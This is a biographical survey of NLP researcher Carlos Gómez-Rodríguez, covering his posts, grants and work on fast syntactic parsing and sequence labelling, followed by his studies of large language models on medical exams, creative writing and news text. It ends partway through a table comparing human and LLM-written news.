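# Carlos Gómez-Rodríguez: a career from parsing to the study of large language models

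## Education, posts and honours at the University of A Coruña

Carlos Gómez-Rodríguez is a full professor of computer science at the University of A Coruña, a public university in Galicia, north-west Spain. His field is natural language processing (NLP), the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to analyse and produce human language. For most of his career he has worked mainly on making computers find the grammatical structure of a sentence accurately and, above all, quickly. In recent years he has also studied large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and he comments on them in public.

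Gómez-Rodríguez's earlier work on parsing is useful for studying large language models. One way to find out how machine-written text differs from human text is to analyse the grammar of large amounts of both, which requires fast programs of the kind he had spent years building. CITIC (2025), the university's research centre for information and communication technologies, reported on a talk he gave at a Kyoto University workshop and said that techniques from his earlier project on fast grammatical analysis had proved useful for comparing large volumes of human and machine text. There is also a more theoretical link. Researchers in his field long treated grammatical analysis as a necessary step towards machines that understand language, and he described it that way himself in 2017. Language models then got very far without it, which gives a specialist in that step an obvious interest in what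 they do instead.

### Sentences, trees and language models

In InTalent's *Carlos Gómez (ERC Starting Grant)* (2017), an interview with the university's talent programme, he said that the ultimate aim of NLP is to enable machines to understand human languages, so that people can talk to computers in their own language and computers can process the enormous amount of text on the internet. His example was the sentence "Peter ate an apple". To understand it, a program has to work out that the action was eating, that Peter (the subject) did it, and that an apple (the object) was eaten. A list of the words would not be enough, since "An apple ate Peter" contains the same four. Parsing means working out this structure automatically, and a parser is a program that does it.

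Parsers usually represent a sentence's structure as either a dependency tree or a constituency tree. A dependency tree links each word to its head, the word it depends on. In "Peter ate an apple", "Peter" and "apple" depend on "ate", "an" depends on "apple", and "ate" is the root because it depends on nothing. A constituency tree groups the words into nested phrases. In the same sentence, "an apple" is a phrase within the larger phrase "ate an apple", which combines with "Peter" to form the whole sentence. Gómez-Rodríguez has worked on parsers of both kinds.

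A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values. Its developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. After "Peter ate an", a good model gives "apple" a fair probability and "although" almost none. The developers usually then tune the model to follow instructions. This training does not ordinarily require anyone to supply parse trees.

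### Degrees and posts

Gómez-Rodríguez earned a master's-level degree (2005) and a PhD (2009) in computer science at A Coruña. The dates come from an undated biography on the website of FASTPARSE, the parsing project he ran with a grant from the European Research Council (ERC). The ERC is the EU body that awards competitive grants to individual researchers.

His thesis dealt with parsing schemata, a formal notation for describing parsing algorithms, and ways of turning such descriptions into practical parsers. His supervisors were Miguel A. Alonso of A Coruña and Manuel Vilares of the University of Vigo, according to *Parsing Schemata for Practical Text Analysis* (Gómez-Rodríguez, 2010), a two-page summary with the same title as the thesis. He defended the thesis on 5 June 2009 before five examiners, from Sussex, Padua, Seville, Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona and A Coruña. They unanimously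 gave it the grade *sobresaliente cum laude*, with the European Doctorate mention, a label for doctorates that include a research stay in another European country and assessment by foreign experts. An extended version came out as a book in 2010.

It is unclear when he became an associate professor, partly because English uses that title for two different Spanish posts. The English version of the 2017 interview uses it for him. The Spanish version from InTalent has his exact title, *profesor contratado doctor*, a contract post for people with a doctorate, but no starting year. The summary of his thesis has a University of A Coruña address, so he was still attached to the university in early 2010.

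Spain's official gazette prints appointments to permanent civil-service posts in university teaching, so the dates from 2018 onwards are firm. The rector appointed Gómez-Rodríguez *profesor titular*, a tenured rank also translated as associate professor, on 9 October 2018, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 9 de octubre de 2018* (2018). Four years later he became *catedrático*, or full professor, the top rank. The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 11 de octubre de 2022* (2022) places the chair in the field of "Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence", within the Department of Computer Science and Information Technologies. Both times the university had opened a competition for the post in June and a committee had proposed him. He had twenty days from the 2022 resolution's publication on 29 October to take up the chair.

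Gómez-Rodríguez has spent his documented career at one university. This is unusual for a holder of a large European grant, and the InTalent interviewer asked him about it. He said his main reason was the support A Coruña had given him, first with the application and then with the project. He also wanted to work in his own country and create research jobs there, at a time when many Spanish researchers were leaving for lack of funding. He added that the university was young and fairly small, which kept it close to its researchers. At the time of the interview, he was teaching in the faculties of Computer Science and Philology.

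### LyS, CITIC and his collaborators

His research group, Language in the Information Society (LyS), also combines computing and linguistics. Its members come from those two faculties and develop linguistic resources, the data and tools that language software needs. Margarita Alonso Ramos coordinates the group, and Gómez-Rodríguez wins and leads his own projects within it. In 2017 the team for one of these, FASTPARSE, had two postdoctoral researchers and two doctoral students, with backgrounds ranging from linguistics to nuclear physics.

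Gómez-Rodríguez is a researcher at CITIC, the university's ICT research centre, which covers a broad range of computing. In the 2017 interview, he named the centre as one of the university's strengths in computer science. CITIC presents his trips abroad as part of its mission to show that cutting-edge science can come out of Galicia and be useful to society.

Three researchers with the surname Vilares recur in his record. Manuel Vilares, of Vigo, co-supervised his thesis, while Jesús Vilares and David Vilares are colleagues at A Coruña.

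His longest collaboration is with his other supervisor, Miguel A. Alonso, who took his PhD at A Coruña in 2000 and has been a tenured associate professor there since 2003. In February 2009, four months before Gómez-Rodríguez's thesis defence, the two men registered COMPAS, a compiler for parsing schemata. They later led two national projects together. The first, from 2015 to 2018, developed ways to analyse opinions on social networks, and the second, from 2018 to 2021, concerned systems that extract answers to questions from text.

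Jesús Vilares co-authored the early work on that compiler and sat on the thesis committee. His staff profile, the University of Coruña's *Jesús Vilares Ferro*, lists him as a member of LyS and CITIC, with a 2005 doctorate on using NLP to search Spanish text. Alonso was among the supervisors. The University of Coruña's *Publications by the researcher in collaboration with Jesús Vilares Ferro* lists 19 joint items, including papers on fake news and on managing data about antimicrobial resistance. From 2021 to 2024 the two led a national project on named entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and the like in a text. They used sequence labelling, which gives each word in a sentence one label in a single pass.

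His work with David Vilares also centres on sequence labelling. Vilares received his PhD from A Coruña in 2017 and then joined FASTPARSE as a postdoctoral researcher. The two were publishing together by 2013, at first on sentiment analysis (deciding whether a tweet or review is favourable), and turned to parsing by sequence labelling in 2018. The University of Coruña's profile *David Vilares Calvo* lists many of their joint papers on the method, and a doctoral thesis about it by Michalina Strzyz that Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares co-supervised. By the time of that profile, Vilares had a junior teaching post at the university and was running his own research projects.

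Daniel Fernández-González came from Vigo, where he took his master's degree in 2010. He received his doctorate from A Coruña in 2015 and was another of the FASTPARSE postdocs. He specialises in transition-based parsing, in which the program reads a sentence and builds its tree through a series of small actions. In 2019 he and Gómez-Rodríguez published a paper on a faster transition-based method for building constituency trees.

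Gómez-Rodríguez's work with Ramon Ferrer-i-Cancho, who works in quantitative linguistics, is about human language itself and has little to do with computing speed. In a 2022 paper with Juan Luis Esteban and Lluís Alemany-Puig, they started from the common idea that pressure to save effort shapes languages, and tried to measure how far it does. They used the distance between each word and its head. In "Peter ate an apple", the link from "apple" to "ate" spans two positions and the other two links span one each, for a total of four. The order "Peter ate apple an" would total three, so the English sentence is close to the minimum but does not reach it.

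### The national prize and the publication count

Gómez-Rodríguez won the 2022 María Andresa Casamayor prize, for mathematics and information and communication technologies. Spain has given its National Research Prizes since 1982, and in 2022 the Ministry of Science and Innovation added a parallel set, including this one, for researchers aged 40 or under, according to CSIC's *Los Premios Nacionales de Investigación reconocen el trabajo de seis investigadores* (2022). CITIC calls him a "National Research Award winner", which is true but doesn't distinguish his award from the senior prize in the same area. That prize went in 2022 to Antonio Ros Mulero, for work in geometric analysis.

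The Boletín Oficial del Estado published the formal award in *Orden CIN/1085/2022, de 2 de noviembre* (2022). The jury chose him for the originality and impact of his contributions to algorithms that bring natural language into the digital environments of artificial intelligence. The prize was worth €30,000, the same as the senior ones, and the rules allow a single winner in each area. CSIC, the Spanish national research council, described the awards as the most important recognition for scientific research in Spain. It was celebrating six winners of its own at the time, though the ministry has used much the same words. His "National Research Award" is the young researchers' prize, which has an age limit that narrows the field. CITIC reported that a second of its researchers, Verónica Bolón, won the Casamayor prize in 2024 for work on machine learning.

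Besides the prize and the distinctions attached to his doctorate, his main honours are the European grants.

He has a little over 150 publications, though counts vary by source. The bibliographic database CSAuthors, whose entry *Carlos Gómez-Rodríguez* identifies him by ORCID, lists at least 156 papers from 2005 to September 2025. This overstates the number of separate works, because it includes preprints and sometimes counts a preprint and its published version separately. The University of Coruña's *Publicacións de Carlos Gómez Rodríguez* lists 152 publications up to 2024. The older FASTPARSE biography, from his time as an associate professor, uses a stricter measure and gives one monograph and over 70 peer-reviewed papers.

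The titles in the CSAuthors list also give a rough date for his change of subject. Eight mention large language models, and the earliest are from 2023. Titles on parsing appear throughout the list, from 2005 to 2025.

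## Parsing research and the European grants, 2005 to 2022

Gómez-Rodríguez's early research focused on describing parsers precisely. His later, better-known work made them faster, largely by removing mechanisms he had described earlier.

### Parsing schemata

A published parser usually mixes the logic by which it builds a tree with the programming details that make it run. A parsing schema, an idea that Klaas Sikkel set out in a 1997 book, keeps only the logic. It is a set of deduction rules, each of which states what a parser may conclude about one stretch of a sentence from what it already knows about shorter stretches. Anoop Sarkar (2011), who reviewed Gómez-Rodríguez's book on the subject for the journal *Computational Linguistics*, printed an example that comes to this in plain notation:

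from [B, i, j] and [C, j, k], conclude [A, i, k], if the grammar contains A → B C

The small letters stand for positions between words, so in "Peter ate an apple" 0 comes before "Peter" and 4 comes after "apple". [B, i, j] means that the words between i and j form a unit of type B. If the grammar allows a noun phrase to consist of a determiner and a noun, the rule combines "an", a determiner from 2 to 3, and "apple", a noun from 3 to 4, into a noun phrase from 2 to 4. The same rule then joins "ate" to that phrase to form a verb phrase from 1 to 4, and "Peter" to the verb phrase to form a sentence from 0 to 4, which completes the parse. This rule and another for looking up single words make up CYK, a classic parsing algorithm of the 1960s.

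The rule does not specify how a program should store and retrieve its conclusions. For his thesis, Gómez-Rodríguez wrote a compiler that analysed the rules of a schema, chose suitable data structures and produced a working parser in Java. A researcher could then test an algorithm without programming it by hand, and compare several on equal terms. He used the compiler to test parsers for tree-adjoining grammar, an expressive type of grammar that takes a lot of computation to parse, on a real grammar with wide coverage, whereas earlier comparisons had used toy grammars.

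Because a schema is a piece of logic, it can also be used in proofs. Gómez-Rodríguez proved that some existing parsers for faulty input were correct, and found a general method for adding error repair to parsers that lacked it. He wrote schemata for at least ten dependency parsers, worked out how some derive from others, and devised new algorithms for sentences in which the links between words cross to a limited degree.

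Imperial College Press published the thesis as a 275-page monograph. Sarkar thought that the part on dependency parsing could prove the most popular, but also that it exposed the method's biggest weakness. Deduction can only add conclusions, so no schema can express a step that removes links that form a circle, which one important dependency parser of the time relied on. He also pointed out that schemata generally presuppose a grammar, while many parsers had none and learned instead from treebanks, collections of sentences with trees that people have drawn or checked. The second objection has held up, since the parsers for which Gómez-Rodríguez became known also learn from treebanks and contain no grammar.

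### The FASTPARSE grant

By the mid-2010s parsers were accurate enough to be useful, but they were slow. In *Towards fast natural language parsing* (2017), Gómez-Rodríguez reported that the best constituency parsers processed fewer than 5 English sentences a second on an ordinary computer, or close to 100 with some loss of accuracy. The best dependency parsers processed around 100, and cruder ones 500 to 1,000. These speeds are fine for a program that reads one document at a time, but parsing a billion sentences, a small part of the web, would take a single machine more than six years at 5 sentences a second, nearly four months at 100, and twelve days at 1,000.

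He won an ERC Starting Grant in the 2016 call for FASTPARSE ("Fast Natural Language Parsing for Large-Scale NLP"), his project to close this gap. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists an EU contribution of €1,481,747, which covered the project's entire cost. Work began on 1 February 2017. He had planned for five years, but the last reporting period ended six months beyond that, on 31 July 2022.

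He won the grant on his second attempt. He told InTalent that the project would have been impossible without the money, and that a failed application is not a waste of time because the applicant learns so much from writing it. He advised others to start early and to show their drafts to non-experts as well as experts, since evaluation panels can include both.

He also said in that interview that FASTPARSE was the first project to focus on speed. This may be true of large funded projects, but it is too strong a claim about the field, because Danqi Chen and Christopher Manning had published a dependency parser in 2014 that processed several hundred sentences a second.

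The plan had three lines of research. The first was to store and reuse the analyses of recurring short phrases. The second used a psychological theory that people cope with speech by quickly packing words into chunks; a parser that worked on chunks would have fewer units to process. The third was to look for regularities in treebanks and build parsers that could produce only the kinds of tree that actually occur. The project developed techniques for reuse and chunking, but its fastest parsers came from sequence labelling, which was not in the plan. Sequence labelling does exploit the fact that real sentences rarely nest phrases very deeply, which is the kind of regularity he had been looking for.

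### Parsing as sequence labelling

Sequence labelling was already the standard way to do simpler jobs, such as marking each word as a noun or a verb. It can also represent a dependency tree. Every word in the tree has exactly one head (or is the root), so one label per word is enough if the label gives the head's position. The simplest workable label is the distance to the head, with a plus sign for a head to the right and a minus sign for one to the left.

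| Position | Word | Label | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peter | +1 | 1 + 1 = 2, "ate" |
| 2 | ate | root | none |
| 3 | an | +1 | 3 + 1 = 4, "apple" |
| 4 | apple | −2 | 4 − 2 = 2, "ate" |

The program rebuilds the tree by adding each label to the word's position. In practice each label also names the grammatical relation, such as "subject" for "Peter" and "object" for "apple". A neural network learns from a treebank to predict the labels, so no separate parsing algorithm is needed. The computation grows in proportion to sentence length, and a graphics card can do much of it in parallel. Sometimes the predicted labels don't form a tree, for instance when one points past the end of the sentence. Simple rules repair these cases, mostly by attaching the word to the root.

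Others had tried this for dependency trees with poor results, and one team had concluded in 2018 that competitive parsing needed a more complex kind of network. Strzyz, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2019), in *Viable Dependency Parsing as Sequence Labeling*, showed that an ordinary labelling network was enough if the labels were good. They measured accuracy by the labelled attachment score (LAS), the percentage of words for which a parser finds both the right head and the right relation. On the tuning sentences, labels that gave the head's absolute position produced a LAS of only 42.7, while labels that gave its distance from the word produced 88.7. The best labels, at 91.8, located the head by counting only words of its own class, so the label for "apple" is "first verb to the left".

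A likely reason is that the network has one pattern to learn instead of several. In the longer sentence "Peter ate an expensive red apple", the distance from "apple" to "ate" grows to −4, but "ate" is still the first verb to the left.

Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2018), in *Constituent Parsing as Sequence Labeling*, had already found a way to do the same for constituency trees. Each word's label gives the number of phrases that contain both that word and the next one, and the type of the smallest such phrase. "Peter" and "ate" share only the sentence, so the first label is "1, sentence". "Ate" and "an" share the sentence and the verb phrase, which gives "2, verb phrase". "An" and "apple" share those two and a noun phrase, which gives "3, noun phrase". In their experiments they mostly recorded the change from one count to the next, because this needs fewer different labels. They proved that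 two different trees never get the same labels, as long as no phrase consists of a single smaller unit. Such a phrase, for example a noun phrase made up of "Peter" alone, needs an extra mark.

### What the speed cost in accuracy

The 2018 constituency parsers were tested on section 23 of the Wall Street Journal portion of the Penn Treebank, the usual English benchmark. They ran on modest hardware, either one core of an Intel i7-7700 processor or a GeForce GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card. Accuracy is measured as an F-score, which combines the share of the parser's phrases that are correct with the share of the correct phrases that it finds.

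One of their most accurate parsers scored 90.7 and handled 126 sentences a second on the processor core and 898 on the graphics card. A smaller network scored 89.1 and reached 1,016 on the card. The closest earlier work, a 2015 parser by Oriol Vinyals and colleagues, scored 88.3 at 120 sentences a second on a processor with several cores. The best parser of the day, by Nikita Kitaev and Dan Klein, scored 95.1, more than four points above their 90.7, but handled 70 sentences a second on two graphics cards. Another 2018 parser scored about one point higher than theirs, at 91.8, but was about one-eighth as fast, at 111 sentences a second on one card. These speed comparisons are rough, because many of the figures come from the rivals' own papers and were measured on other machines.

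Strzyz and her co-authors ran their dependency parsers on the same models of processor and graphics card, again with Penn Treebank test sentences. They compared them with parsers by Chen and Manning (2014), Eliyahu Kiperwasser and Yoav Goldberg (2016), Timothy Dozat and Manning (2017), and Xuezhe Ma and colleagues (2018). Kiperwasser and Goldberg's parser uses a network similar to the one in Strzyz's parsers. An asterisk marks speeds taken from the other teams' papers.

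| Parser | Sentences a second, one processor core | Sentences a second, graphics card | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strzyz and colleagues, larger network | 101 | 648 | 91.7 |
| Strzyz and colleagues, smaller network | 267 | 777 | 91.0 |
| Kiperwasser and Goldberg | 76 | – | 91.9 |
| Chen and Manning | 654* | – | 89.6 |
| Dozat and Manning | – | 411* | 94.1 |
| Ma and colleagues | – | 10 | 94.2 |

The larger network was some 65 times faster than the parser of Ma and colleagues, but less than twice as fast as Dozat and Manning's, which was almost as accurate as Ma's. The network was about two and a half points less accurate than both, getting roughly eight words in a hundred wrong where the best parsers got six wrong.

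The comparison with Kiperwasser and Goldberg is the most informative because the networks are alike and the systems differ mainly in whether they use a parsing algorithm. Strzyz and her co-authors got almost the same accuracy and more speed without one. When they repeated the comparison in eight languages, from Ancient Greek to Tamil, their parser was faster in all eight and more accurate in three. However, it needed more training data to reach comparable accuracy, a drawback for languages with small treebanks.

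CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, the project's final report, gives the speed of the FASTPARSE parsers as "in the range of a thousand sentences per second on consumer hardware". The published figures match this for a graphics card, but on a single processor core the more accurate versions parsed little more than 100 sentences per second.

### Pointer networks

The project also pursued accuracy as a goal in itself. In *Left-to-Right Dependency Parsing with Pointer Networks*, Fernández-González and Gómez-Rodríguez (2019) built on the parser of Ma and colleagues, which uses a pointer network, a neural network that selects a position in its input. That parser works down from the root and finds the dependents of each word, so a sentence of n words takes 2n − 1 steps. The new parser instead goes through the sentence from left to right and links each word to its head, which takes n steps.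 "Peter ate an apple" therefore takes four steps instead of seven. The parser rules out any link that would create a cycle. On the Penn Treebank it reached a labelled attachment score (LAS) of 94.43, then the best result for a single parser of its type, against 94.19 for the original, and it ran at 23 sentences a second against 10. It also did better in nine of twelve languages, mostly by small margins. It was still far slower than sequence labelling, partly because the network compares each word with every other. A later version, in *Dependency Parsing with Bottom-up Hierarchical Pointer Networks* (2021), raised the accuracy again by feeding the partly built tree back into the network.

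### SALSA: fast parsing for opinions

SALSA ("efficient Syntactic Analysis for Large-scale Sentiment Analysis"), the follow-up grant, was meant to turn fast parsing into a product. The ERC funded it through its Proof of Concept scheme, which helps holders of its larger grants bring results closer to the market. *Dancing in the syntax forest* (Gómez-Rodríguez, Imran and colleagues, 2024) gives the budget as €150,000. The project ran from 1 February 2023 to 31 July 2024, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*.

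Gómez-Rodríguez and colleagues use two opinions of a phone to explain why grammar is needed. In one, the phone is expensive and "not at all good", and in the other it is good and "not at all expensive". SentiStrength, a fast program that works mainly by counting favourable and unfavourable words, gives both the same result. A parser finds which word "not" applies to. Rules can then reverse that word's value and add up the values through the parse tree, which a user can follow to see how the program reached its result.

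There was already good reason to think that a fast, slightly less accurate parser would be enough for this. In *How Important is Syntactic Parsing Accuracy?*, Gómez-Rodríguez, Alonso-Alonso and Vilares (2017) had applied the same sentiment rules to the output of several parsers and found no significant difference in the results. They concluded that it made sense to use the fastest parser.

Imran, Kellert and Gómez-Rodríguez tested the idea with a sequence-labelling parser in *A syntax-injected approach for faster and more accurate sentiment analysis* (2024), which was published in a journal in January 2026. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, their whole system processed 182 to 204 sentences a second, depending on the dictionary of opinion words. With the same rules and Stanza, a widely used conventional parser, it processed 52 to 55. VADER, a popular program that does no parsing, processed only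 14, which is surprisingly slow for such a simple method. The comparison with Stanza is more informative because only the parser differs.

The new parser was faster but clearly less accurate, with a LAS of 77 on English against Stanza's 86. This hardly affected sentiment classification. On English hotel reviews, with the same dictionary, the system classified 78.9% correctly as positive, negative or neutral, against 79.6% with Stanza. VADER got 69.9%. The new parser gave the better result in nine of twelve combinations of dictionary and review collection. CORDIS describes the lack of any loss in sentiment accuracy as unexpected, though the 2017 study had suggested it.

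Imran and colleagues found that a system based on RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than today's LLMs, did better still. On about 108,000 Spanish travel reviews with five-star ratings, it got 68.8% right, while the best version of their own system got 59.6%. Its developer had trained it on reviews of the same kind. It ran at 110 sentences a second, a little over half their system's speed. They argue that such models often lose their lead on texts unlike their training data, which is a fair point, but this experiment didn't test it. Their own parser is also a small language model, DistilBERT, trained further to produce tree labels.

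By the end of the grant, the team had a demonstration system and favourable reactions from potential customers and partners. CORDIS lists real pilot programmes and commercialisation as future work.

### Where large language models leave the parser

In 2017 Gómez-Rodríguez listed machine translation, question answering and automatic summarisation among the applications that rely on parsing. *We can still parse using syntactic rules* (2026) argues for explicit grammar but concedes that most advanced translation and question-answering systems now seem to do without a parser. LLMs have made a separate parsing step largely unnecessary for these uses, so its speed is no longer the obstacle that FASTPARSE set out to remove.

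Conventional parsers still have advantages when someone wants the tree itself. Afridi, Ali and Passarotti (2026), in *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing*, asked two freely downloadable LLMs, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to parse 2,077 English sentences from the web. With three well-chosen examples in the prompt, the models reached a LAS of 72.4 and 73.2, while Stanza scored 88.0. Neither model was close to the strongest of late 2026, so these scores don't show the best an LLM can do. Further training on trees also closes most of the gap. In *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing Accuracy of LLMs* (2025), two Llama models with such training scored about 90 on English, against about 91.5 for conventional parsers. But those models have 8 and 13 billion adjustable values, while one of the conventional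 parsers has around 200 million, so the Llama models are much slower and more expensive to run over millions of sentences.

Some of the remaining demand for parsing comes from research on language models. The experimental models in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) take syntax trees as input, so a parser has to process their training and test text first. Linguists also need large numbers of trees, as does anyone comparing the grammar of human and machine writing, which Gómez-Rodríguez later did.

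## From parsing to the study of language models, 2019 to 2026

While FASTPARSE was running, Gómez-Rodríguez began testing what language technology could and couldn't do, and the grant helped pay for the work. The early studies dealt with exam questions and grammar. From 2023 he also studied text generated by LLMs.

### An exam for machines

In 2019, programs could do well on many tests of question answering by matching surface clues. In *HEAD-QA*, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2019) built a harder test from the exams that Spain's health ministry sets for graduates who want a specialist post. Candidates in medicine, nursing, pharmacology, psychology, biology and chemistry prepare for a year or more. The researchers collected 6,765 multiple-choice questions from the 2013 to 2017 exams and used Google's translator to make an English version, because the best programs usually worked only in English.

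No program came close to passing. The best, a plain search engine, got 34.6% of the questions right in English. It searched Wikipedia for each question together with each possible answer and chose the answer with the best match. Four neural networks scored between 27.5% and 29.1%, about as well as always choosing the longest answer (28.1%). Official marking gives three points for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. On the 2016 medicine exam, the search engine earned 124 points. The pass mark was 207, and the ten best candidates averaged 592.

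*HEAD-QA v2* (Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2025) extended the test to 12,751 questions from ten years of exams and evaluated four freely downloadable LLMs on it. The largest, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, got 83% right in both Spanish and English. The 8-billion-parameter version got 70% in English but only 62% in Spanish.

More elaborate prompts hardly helped. Adding worked examples changed the large model's score by a fraction of a point. Asking it to reason briefly before answering lowered its score by about one point and the smallest model's by three to five. Supplying passages from medical textbooks didn't help either, though the books were in English and meant for the American licensing exam. When the researchers scored each answer separately by the probability the model assigned to it, the large model's score fell sharply, to 54% in English, probably because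 it could no longer compare the options.

Correa-Guillén and colleagues conclude that scale and the model's own reasoning ability matter most. Their experiment supports the conclusion about scale, but it did not measure reasoning separately, and a model can answer many exam questions from memory. The ministry publishes the exams, and all of these predate Llama 3.1, so its training text may have included some of them. The team could not afford to test leading commercial models, and the four models it did test are now old. The result on step-by-step reasoning is probably the most outdated, since the prompt asked for a few short steps and developers now train models to reason at length.

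Other groups still use the questions. *TELLME* (2026) lists HEAD-QA among its medical tests, and *Medmarks* (2026), a large suite of medical tests, includes the second version. *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (2025) introduced an alternative set of 5,621 questions from the same ministry's exams of 2020 to 2024. This set shares no questions with the original HEAD-QA, but it covers three of the same years as the second version, so scores on those two are not independent evidence.

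### How much grammar a model picks up

Gómez-Rodríguez had developed sequence labelling for fast parsing, but it also proved useful for examining language models. In *Assessment of Pre-Trained Models Across Languages and Grammars*, Muñoz-Ortiz, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2023) used it to test how much syntax a multilingual model learns from plain text. They froze each model's values and added one simple layer to turn the model's internal numbers for each word into a tree label. A layer that simple should not be able to learn grammar alone, so any success should come from what the model already represents. As a check, they repeated the test with random values in place of the trained ones.

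They used 13 dependency treebanks, 10 constituency treebanks and four models: multilingual BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and two versions of CANINE. All four were trained to fill in gaps in text, and none is a chatbot. The models did not represent constituency trees better than dependency trees. CANINE, which processes text character by character, represented syntax less well than the models that process it in larger pieces.

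The most useful finding was that a language's presence in the training text mattered more than the number of example trees. Guajajara, an indigenous language of Brazil, was not in the training text of any of the models. With one way of encoding the trees, XLM-RoBERTa had a labelled attachment score of 19.0 on Guajajara with its trained values and 35.3 with random ones. What the model had learned from a hundred other languages therefore lowered its score, at least with so simple a layer. The Guajajara treebank has only 284 sentences, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The team also acknowledges that, with this method, the added layer may use clues from meaning as well as grammar. The results are weak evidence about current LLMs, which are far larger and are trained differently.

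Another reason multilingual models work less well for smaller languages is that multilingual BERT often splits their words into unsuitable pieces. One remedy is to train a model on a single language. Gómez-Rodríguez helped build two such BERT-type models, *Bertinho* (2021) for Galician and BERTbek for Uzbek, which the University of A Coruña lists among his 2024 papers, at a workshop on under-resourced languages. He had already worked on Uzbek opinion data and a tool for converting between the Uzbek alphabets. Another group's Uzbek model, *UzBERT* (2021), provides some support for the approach, since it was much better than multilingual BERT at guessing missing words. Such models are trained on that task, so this is weaker evidence than an improvement on a practical task. For Galician, Rodríguez, Paniagua Suárez and colleagues have since trained multilingual LLMs further on Galician text instead,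 and found in *Continued Pretraining and Interpretability-Based Evaluation for Low-Resource Languages* that even small collections of text helped if the quality was high.

### Ignatius J. Reilly against a pterodactyl

In spring 2023 Gómez-Rodríguez and Paul Williams, who teaches creative writing in Australia, asked LLMs and people to write an epic story in the style of the novelist John Kennedy Toole. The story had to be about a duel between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. As they explain in *A Confederacy of Models* (2023), they chose such an odd premise so that no model could adapt an existing story, and they kept it off the internet until the models had answered.

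Twelve LLMs wrote five stories each, and five honours and postgraduate students of creative writing wrote one each, for a total of 65. Ten raters with the same kind of training each marked 13 stories, one by each LLM and one by a person, without knowing which was which. Every story got two sets of marks. The rubric had ten items worth ten points each. Five covered general craft: readability, narrative elements such as imagery and dialogue, spelling and structure, plot, and originality. The other five covered the demands of the prompt: Toole's style, the epic genre, the combat, the two characters, and dark humour.

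| Writer | Total out of 100 | Originality | Dark humour | Epic genre | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 80.2 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| Claude 1.2 | 74.4 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| Human writers | 70.1 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Bing Chat | 69.5 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 63.0 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Koala (best open model) | 60.0 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
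| Alpaca (lowest score) | 32.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

GPT-4 beat the students by about ten points, but more than half of that lead came from two items, the epic genre and the combat. The students may have written good comic stories that weren't very epic. They came first for originality and almost first for humour. The models' humour scores were also sharply divided, with three models scoring 6 or more and the other nine 3.4 or less.

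The sample is small, and the statistical tests are less favourable to GPT-4 than the scores in the table. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams found no significant difference in total scores between the students and any of the six best models. GPT-4 scored significantly higher only when the researchers pooled the marks for all ten items, which gave them 100 marks per writer instead of ten. One rater's ten marks for a story are not independent, so the pooled test makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Agreement between raters was moderate. The safest conclusion is that the best LLMs of early 2023 wrote about as well as five trained students on one short task, which is close to what the two researchers conclude.

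A few months later, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. They compared stories by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude with stories from the *New Yorker*, and their raters scored the LLMs' stories clearly lower. The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. The *New Yorker* stories came from highly successful authors, including Nobel laureates, who had written whatever they liked, while the LLMs had to write new stories to those authors' plots. The stories were also more than three times as long as those in the earlier study. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams think that the stronger authors and their greater freedom explain most of the difference. This seems right, though no experiment has tested the two factors separately.

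In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tried to explain why studies of AI fiction keep contradicting each other. They used 1,471 stories and 101 readers from five earlier datasets, and found two broad kinds of reader. One group, mostly non-experts, cared about readability and richness of text, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about themes, rhetorical variety and how the emotion develops. A study's result therefore depends partly on which readers it recruits as judges.

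Others have sometimes drawn stronger conclusions from the duel than it supports. *Pron vs Prompt* (2024) cites it as evidence that LLMs can outperform average humans at short creative tasks, but the study included only five human writers, all of them creative writing students rather than average humans. *The Unlikely Duel* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams, 2024) summarises the same experiment and adds no newer models. The experiment's ranking of LLMs is now of historical interest only.

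### Measuring the language of news

His next comparison of people and LLMs was *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2023). Instead of using human judges, the researchers tested whether the two kinds of text differ in ways that a program can count. They used four sizes of the original LLaMA, plus Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B. The final version, from August 2024, uses 13,371 *New York Times* articles published between October 2023 and January 2024, after the release of all these models. The researchers gave each model an article's headline and the first three words of its opening paragraph, then compared the model's continuation with the real paragraph.

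| Measure | Human text | Range across the six LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Different words per 1,000 | 491 | 424–466 |
| Sentences of more than 40 words | 12% | 4–5% |
| Adjectives, share of all words | 7.6% | 6.7–6.9% |
| Pronouns, share of all words | 5.3% | 6.1–7.3% |
| Auxiliary verbs, share of all words | 3.8% | 5.4–6.0% |
| Noun phrases, share of all phrases | 42.9% | 40.0–41.4% |
| Verb phrases, share of all phrases | 18.1% | 20.0–20.6% |
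| Texts labelled as fearful | 10.8% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Texts labelled as joyful | 8.3% | 8.5–9.8% |
| Masculine pronouns per feminine pronoun | 1.71 | 1.64–1.89 |

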